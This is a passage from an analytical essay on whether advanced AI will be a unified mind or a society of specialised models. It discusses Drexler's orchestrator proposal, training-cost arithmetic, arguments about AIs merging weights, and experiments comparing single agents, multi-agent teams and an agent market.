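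The tests can disagree, but they don't need to be combined into a single verdict because each predicts something different. Shared memory lets a system notice connections between domains. Shared goals remove the need for contracts and payment between its parts. Fast communication lets the parts work together on one step of a problem instead of splitting it into separate jobs.

### Drexler's case for many specialists

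Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects advanced AI to be a system of many specialised models. He proposed this in 2019 under the name "Comprehensive AI Services", and *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) updates the argument for language models:

- Knowledge has a compact core of general principles, surrounded by domains that branch into ever narrower ones.
- The cost of training a model grows with the square of its size, so putting all knowledge into one model is impractical.
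- Many smaller models can hold more in total for the same cost.
- A general model can act as an orchestrator, which divides work among the specialists and combines their results.

Generality then becomes a specialised role, filled by an orchestrator. Drexler compares the orchestrator with the prefrontal cortex in a brain, the central processor in a computer, and the main contractor that assembles an aircraft from other firms' parts. An orchestrator would have a narrow range of action and broad but mostly shallow knowledge, because knowing what to ask for matters more in this role than knowing the answers.

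Drexler illustrates how this might look with Biomni, a biomedical system in which one language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His evidence for a wider industry trend is weaker, and includes an AI-written summary that he asks readers not to cite as fact.

The arithmetic about cost is correct, given its assumptions. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, cost grows with the square of model size. A model with 500 billion parameters therefore costs as much to train as 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 100 models would have 5 trillion parameters in total, ten times as many as the large one.

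The hundred specialists would also need more text in total. Each would train on a tenth as many tokens as the large model, so together they would train on ten times as many. If the large model already used most of the good text that exists, the specialists would have to share much of their training text.

Some repetition is unavoidable, because every specialist has to learn the core, including language and logic. Suppose the core takes up the same number of parameters in every model and the rest are free for specialised knowledge. The table shows how many billion parameters each plan would have for specialised knowledge.

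| Size of the core | One model of 500 | 100 models of 50 | 10,000 models of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 4,900 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 490 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 470 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 45 | 455 | 500 | 0 |

A zero means that the models are too small to hold even the core. If the core takes k billion parameters and each model has m billion, the same budget pays for 500²/m² models, and their total room for specialised knowledge is

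(500²/m²) × (m − k).

The best specialist is twice the size of the core (m = 2k). If the core takes 30 billion parameters, the best use of the budget is about 69 models with 60 billion parameters each. If the core takes 250 billion or more, one large model is best.

Real networks don't store knowledge in separate boxes like this, and nobody knows how large the core is. Drexler's examples suggest it may be fairly small. They include a general model with 8 billion parameters that is respectable at coding and mathematics, and one with 24 billion that excels at chemistry tasks. Models for vision or speech recognition are usually smaller still. But a model whose core is large enough to answer chemistry questions might still fail to identify one that is really about law.

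Sharing the core would avoid the repetition. One way is to train a general model once and fine-tune copies of it for different domains, which Drexler agrees would reduce the computation needed to specialise. Another is a mixture of experts, whose shared layers can hold the core. Drexler says that mixtures reduce computation by a constant factor without changing how it grows with size, which is true if larger mixtures use the same share of their parameters on each token. But a designer could keep the number of parameters used on each token at 50 billion and add more experts. On Drexler's assumptions, a mixture with 5,000 billion parameters would then take the same computation to train as his 100 separate models. It would have the same total capacity and need to store the core only once.

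So the square law is a good argument for specialised parts, but it doesn't show that the parts should be separate models. Drexler discusses several other advantages of separate models. Their owners can update one without retraining the rest, a hospital can build a cardiology model from its own expertise, and people can see what passes between the parts. He admits that specialising has been expensive because somebody has to choose the domain, prepare the data and judge the results. He expects AI to take over much of that work, and also to choose specialists and keep track of what each one needs to know.

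Drexler also expects models to start exchanging their internal representations instead of text. If they did, his system would do better on the tests for unity, and it would be harder to say whether it was a society of models or one model with many parts.

### Merging instead of trading

Competition might push separate minds to merge. The mailing-list post *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* argues that brains process information well partly because their parts share it freely. Human minds running on computers could connect in the same way, and groups that did so would have an advantage over groups of separate individuals.

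A critic of economists' forecasts about AI takes the more radical view that AIs able to merge would not need an economy. The critic argues that people trade because of human limitations. They learn slowly, can pass on only part of what they know by explaining it, and can't use one brain for law and medicine at the same time. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass its weights to another AI. Prices, contracts and property would then be as unnecessary as trade between the two halves of a brain. The critic adds that the best general models already lead at nearly every task, and that specialised models which beat them usually lose their lead within months.

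That last point fits much of the evidence on medical and educational models, but the argument about trade goes too far. Computing hardware would still be scarce, and a processor working on law can't work on medicine at the same time. As Hayek pointed out, even a single planner would need something like prices to compare the uses of scarce resources. A merged mind might not need its parts to pay one another, but it would still have to decide which work was worth doing.

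A network's knowledge of contract law is also harder to copy than a file, because it is mixed in with everything else the network has learned. Adding it to a chemistry model requires a way to combine two sets of weights without damaging either skill.

Other participants raised several objections, beginning with finite context. A model may be the best at nearly everything, but not all at once, because each job needs different information in its limited working memory. The proponent distinguished the instructions about which job to do, which any mind needs however capable it is, from the experience needed to do the job, and argued that one machine could hold the experience for many jobs and switch between them. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and much of what they learn is general skill that an AI would already have. The proponent therefore expects the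 rest, such as who the clients are and what they want, to be quite small.

One objector agreed that a single model might learn any job quickly (breadth of learning) but doubted that it could know all jobs at once (breadth of knowledge). The objector expected important new contexts to appear at least as fast as models gained the capacity to learn them. The proponent accepted that the number of possible contexts is enormous but asked whether that many matter economically. Neither gave figures, and the answer probably depends on how many other powerful minds are producing new things to know.

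A group in which everybody keeps up with everybody else has a surprisingly low limit. Suppose that absorbing a discovery takes a fraction a of the time needed to make it. If N copies share everything they discover, each can spend only 1/(1 + a(N − 1)) of its time on new discoveries. The whole group then discovers as much as

N/(1 + a(N − 1))

copies working full-time, which is never more than 1/a. If a is one-fiftieth, as in the earlier example of a mind keeping up with its equals, 51 copies do the work of about 25, and 1,001 copies do the work of only 48. Beyond that, adding copies achieves almost nothing unless they stop trying to know everything, and then they become specialists in what they know.

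Merging weights could remove this limit, because a single update can serve every copy. AI companies already train large models in a similar way. Many processors work through different text at the same time, and the system averages the resulting changes to the weights. But the combined update still has to fit into one model, and the objector feared that forgetting older skills would become a serious problem at a global scale. The proponent expected research on continual learning to solve it. Copies could also share summaries or internal representations instead of everything they had experienced. This seems reasonable for most work, but a summary leaves out whatever its writer thought unimportant, and another domain sometimes needs the missing detail.

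More intelligence might not remove the need to keep information private. Companies have internal documents, and users have preferences, that they don't want every copy of a mind to see. If two copies worked for opposite sides in the licence dispute, each client would insist that its copy not share memories with the other. The copies would stay separate because people wanted them to, even if merging was easy. This reason would disappear only if the mind had no clients or rivals to keep secrets from.

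The last objection concerns trust. An AI that receives new weights needs to know that the weights will serve its interests. One participant compared this with software, where copying somebody else's code is easy but integrating it takes a lot of work and may introduce security risks. Another pointed out that AIs could learn to defraud each other, however general their abilities were. The original argument relies on a unified mind being able to observe all its parts. That ability would help once the mind was unified, but AIs with different owners and goals would still need a reason to join.

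Sotala and Valpola think that merging could create trust, since each mind would see that the other was committed to their common goal. But a mind would have to open itself to the other before it received this assurance. Sotala and Valpola also describe degrees of merging, from occasional exchanges of information to full integration, so two cautious minds could start with a limited connection and extend it as they learned more about each other.

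### Experiments with single agents and teams

Researchers have mostly compared single AI agents with teams of copies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of work up to August 2026, concludes that organising agents into teams adds specialisation but also raises costs and makes failures more correlated. It also notes that some reported gains may come from the extra computation that teams use.

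Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the text that a model writes while working out an answer. They tested four language models on two sets of questions that each take several facts to answer. The teams came in five designs: agents worked through the steps in order, divided up subtasks, took roles such as sceptic and fact-finder, debated, or answered separately and let a judge choose. Every agent in a team was a copy of the same model with different instructions.

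| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% |

These are averages over all the models and questions. The teams won only at the lowest limit, where Tran and Kiela say no system could reason usefully. At the highest limits, the difference was too small to matter. Some individual results differed from the averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, debate beat the ordinary single agent on the harder set of questions at every limit.

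Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory. If C is everything a single agent can see, M is the messages that team members pass on, and Y is the correct answer, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages come from C, so they can't contain more information about the answer than C does. Anything a team could do with the messages, a single agent could do by writing the same messages to itself.

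This argument assumes that the single agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it doesn't by corrupting the text that the agents received. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team that worked in steps, but at 70% the team was clearly better. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences didn't give the team the same advantage. A single agent also wouldn't have all the information if knowledge were dispersed in the way Hayek described.

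Teams can find answers that a single agent misses. On 1,175 of the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 correctly alone and 337 correctly as a team working in steps. The team was right on 72 questions that the single agent got wrong. A perfect judge choosing between the two would have been right on 461 questions, or 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent. So even identical copies can benefit from working differently, if there is a reliable way to choose between their answers.

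A single agent can also play every role in a team. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that it will give the same responses as the team, with the same probabilities, if all the agents use the same model and the single agent sees the same instructions and history at each step. The proof also assumes that tools behave predictably and that the rule for choosing the next role depends only on the visible history.

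In the experiments, the single agent kept the whole conversation, so it often had more information than the separate agents had. On six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, replacing existing teams with one agent changed scores by anywhere from a gain of 1.0 percentage point to a loss of 3.7. One agent matched or beat, by up to 0.7 points, the teams that a new algorithm had designed to suit single-agent use.

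The single agent was usually cheaper because it didn't need to process the same text again for each role. On one set of questions, the cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. These costs are estimates that assume ideal reuse of earlier processing. When the researchers measured running times on another model, replacing a team with one agent changed the time per problem only slightly, from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds for one team and from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds for another.

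A small pilot combined GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in one team. The mixed team beat the best single-model team on two of the six benchmarks, by 0.1 and 0.4 points, tied on one and did worse on three. The proof doesn't cover mixed teams, since one model can't reproduce another's responses. Both models were general models, so the pilot didn't test specialists either.

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system closer to Drexler's design in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* An orchestrator with 8 billion parameters directed three sub-agents, one each for searching the web, running code and reading files. They compared this team with two single models, of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, that could use the tools directly. The scores below are for versions in which the orchestrator or single model could think before acting.

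| Benchmark | Team led by the 8-billion model | Single 8-billion model | Single 32-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that need tools (GAIA) | 23.0 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | 58.6 | 45.5 | 60.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 55.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 |
| Questions needing several facts (MuSiQue) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

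The team beat the larger model only in mathematics, but it beat the single model of its own size on all five benchmarks. Specialisation may not be the reason, because the team also kept an organised summary of its progress, while the single models reread the whole conversation at every turn. A single model with the same kind of summary would have been a better comparison.

The orchestrator's ability mattered much more than the sub-agents' ability. On tasks that need tools, an orchestrator that could think scored 23.0 with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 with sub-agents of 32 billion. This supports Drexler's view that coordination is a demanding role in its own right. It is weak evidence about deep expertise, because the sub-agents differed in their tools, not in what they had learned. Small models may simply be good enough at searching the web and running code.

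### A market in which the generalist did not take over

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a generalist with specialists most directly, using an artificial economy inspired by Hayek. At each step of a task, every agent decides whether it has something to contribute. Of the agents that do, the one with the highest fixed bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Agents earn money when the task succeeds, and each pays regular rent. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and makes new ones by modifying the instructions of both successful and failed agents.

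In a test on financial research, each agent in the economy started with only one of four tools. After training on 30 tasks, the economy averaged 52.5% over several runs, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45.0%. On mathematics, the economy averaged 43.9%, well below the 51.9% scored by a single agent without restrictions. Qi and colleagues emphasise the economy's best run, which scored 57.0%.

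Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools to the financial economy, to see whether it would drive out the specialists. The number of generalists rose briefly after about 11 tasks, then fell back to one, while the specialists in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The agents' instructions suggest why. The filings specialist learned precise rules, such as checking that a figure came from the right fiscal year and covered the whole company, whereas the generalist collected broad advice about being careful at every stage, which gave it less of an advantage at any particular step.

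This is evidence that breadth can be a disadvantage when instructions have to stay short and clear. But the generalist and the specialists were the same model, with the same knowledge and abilities, and differed only in their instructions, tools, bids and wealth. The experiment shows how a market divides work among copies, but not that a mind with specialised knowledge would beat one with general knowledge. The generalist also survived, so it was still somewhat useful in the market.

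The same economy sometimes favoured broader agents. In a test on scientific research, an early success took ten steps and involved all five roles, with one agent repeatedly checking another's calculations. The agents that did the calculations later learned to check their own work. A protein-purification problem then took three steps and three roles, even though the checkers were still available, though a problem soon afterwards took ten steps again. So experience led some agents to take on parts of other agents' jobs, at least on the easier problems.

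None of these four experiments used agents trained separately in different fields. The medical study by Wang, Hu and colleagues did, but its specialists could analyse kinds of data that the general models handled badly. The success of its mixed teams therefore doesn't show whether separate minds are better than one mind with the same training. A fairer test would train a mixture of experts and a set of separate specialists on the same data, with the same total computation, and give the specialists an orchestrator. It should include problems that draw on several fields without naming those fields, because shared memory ought to help most there.
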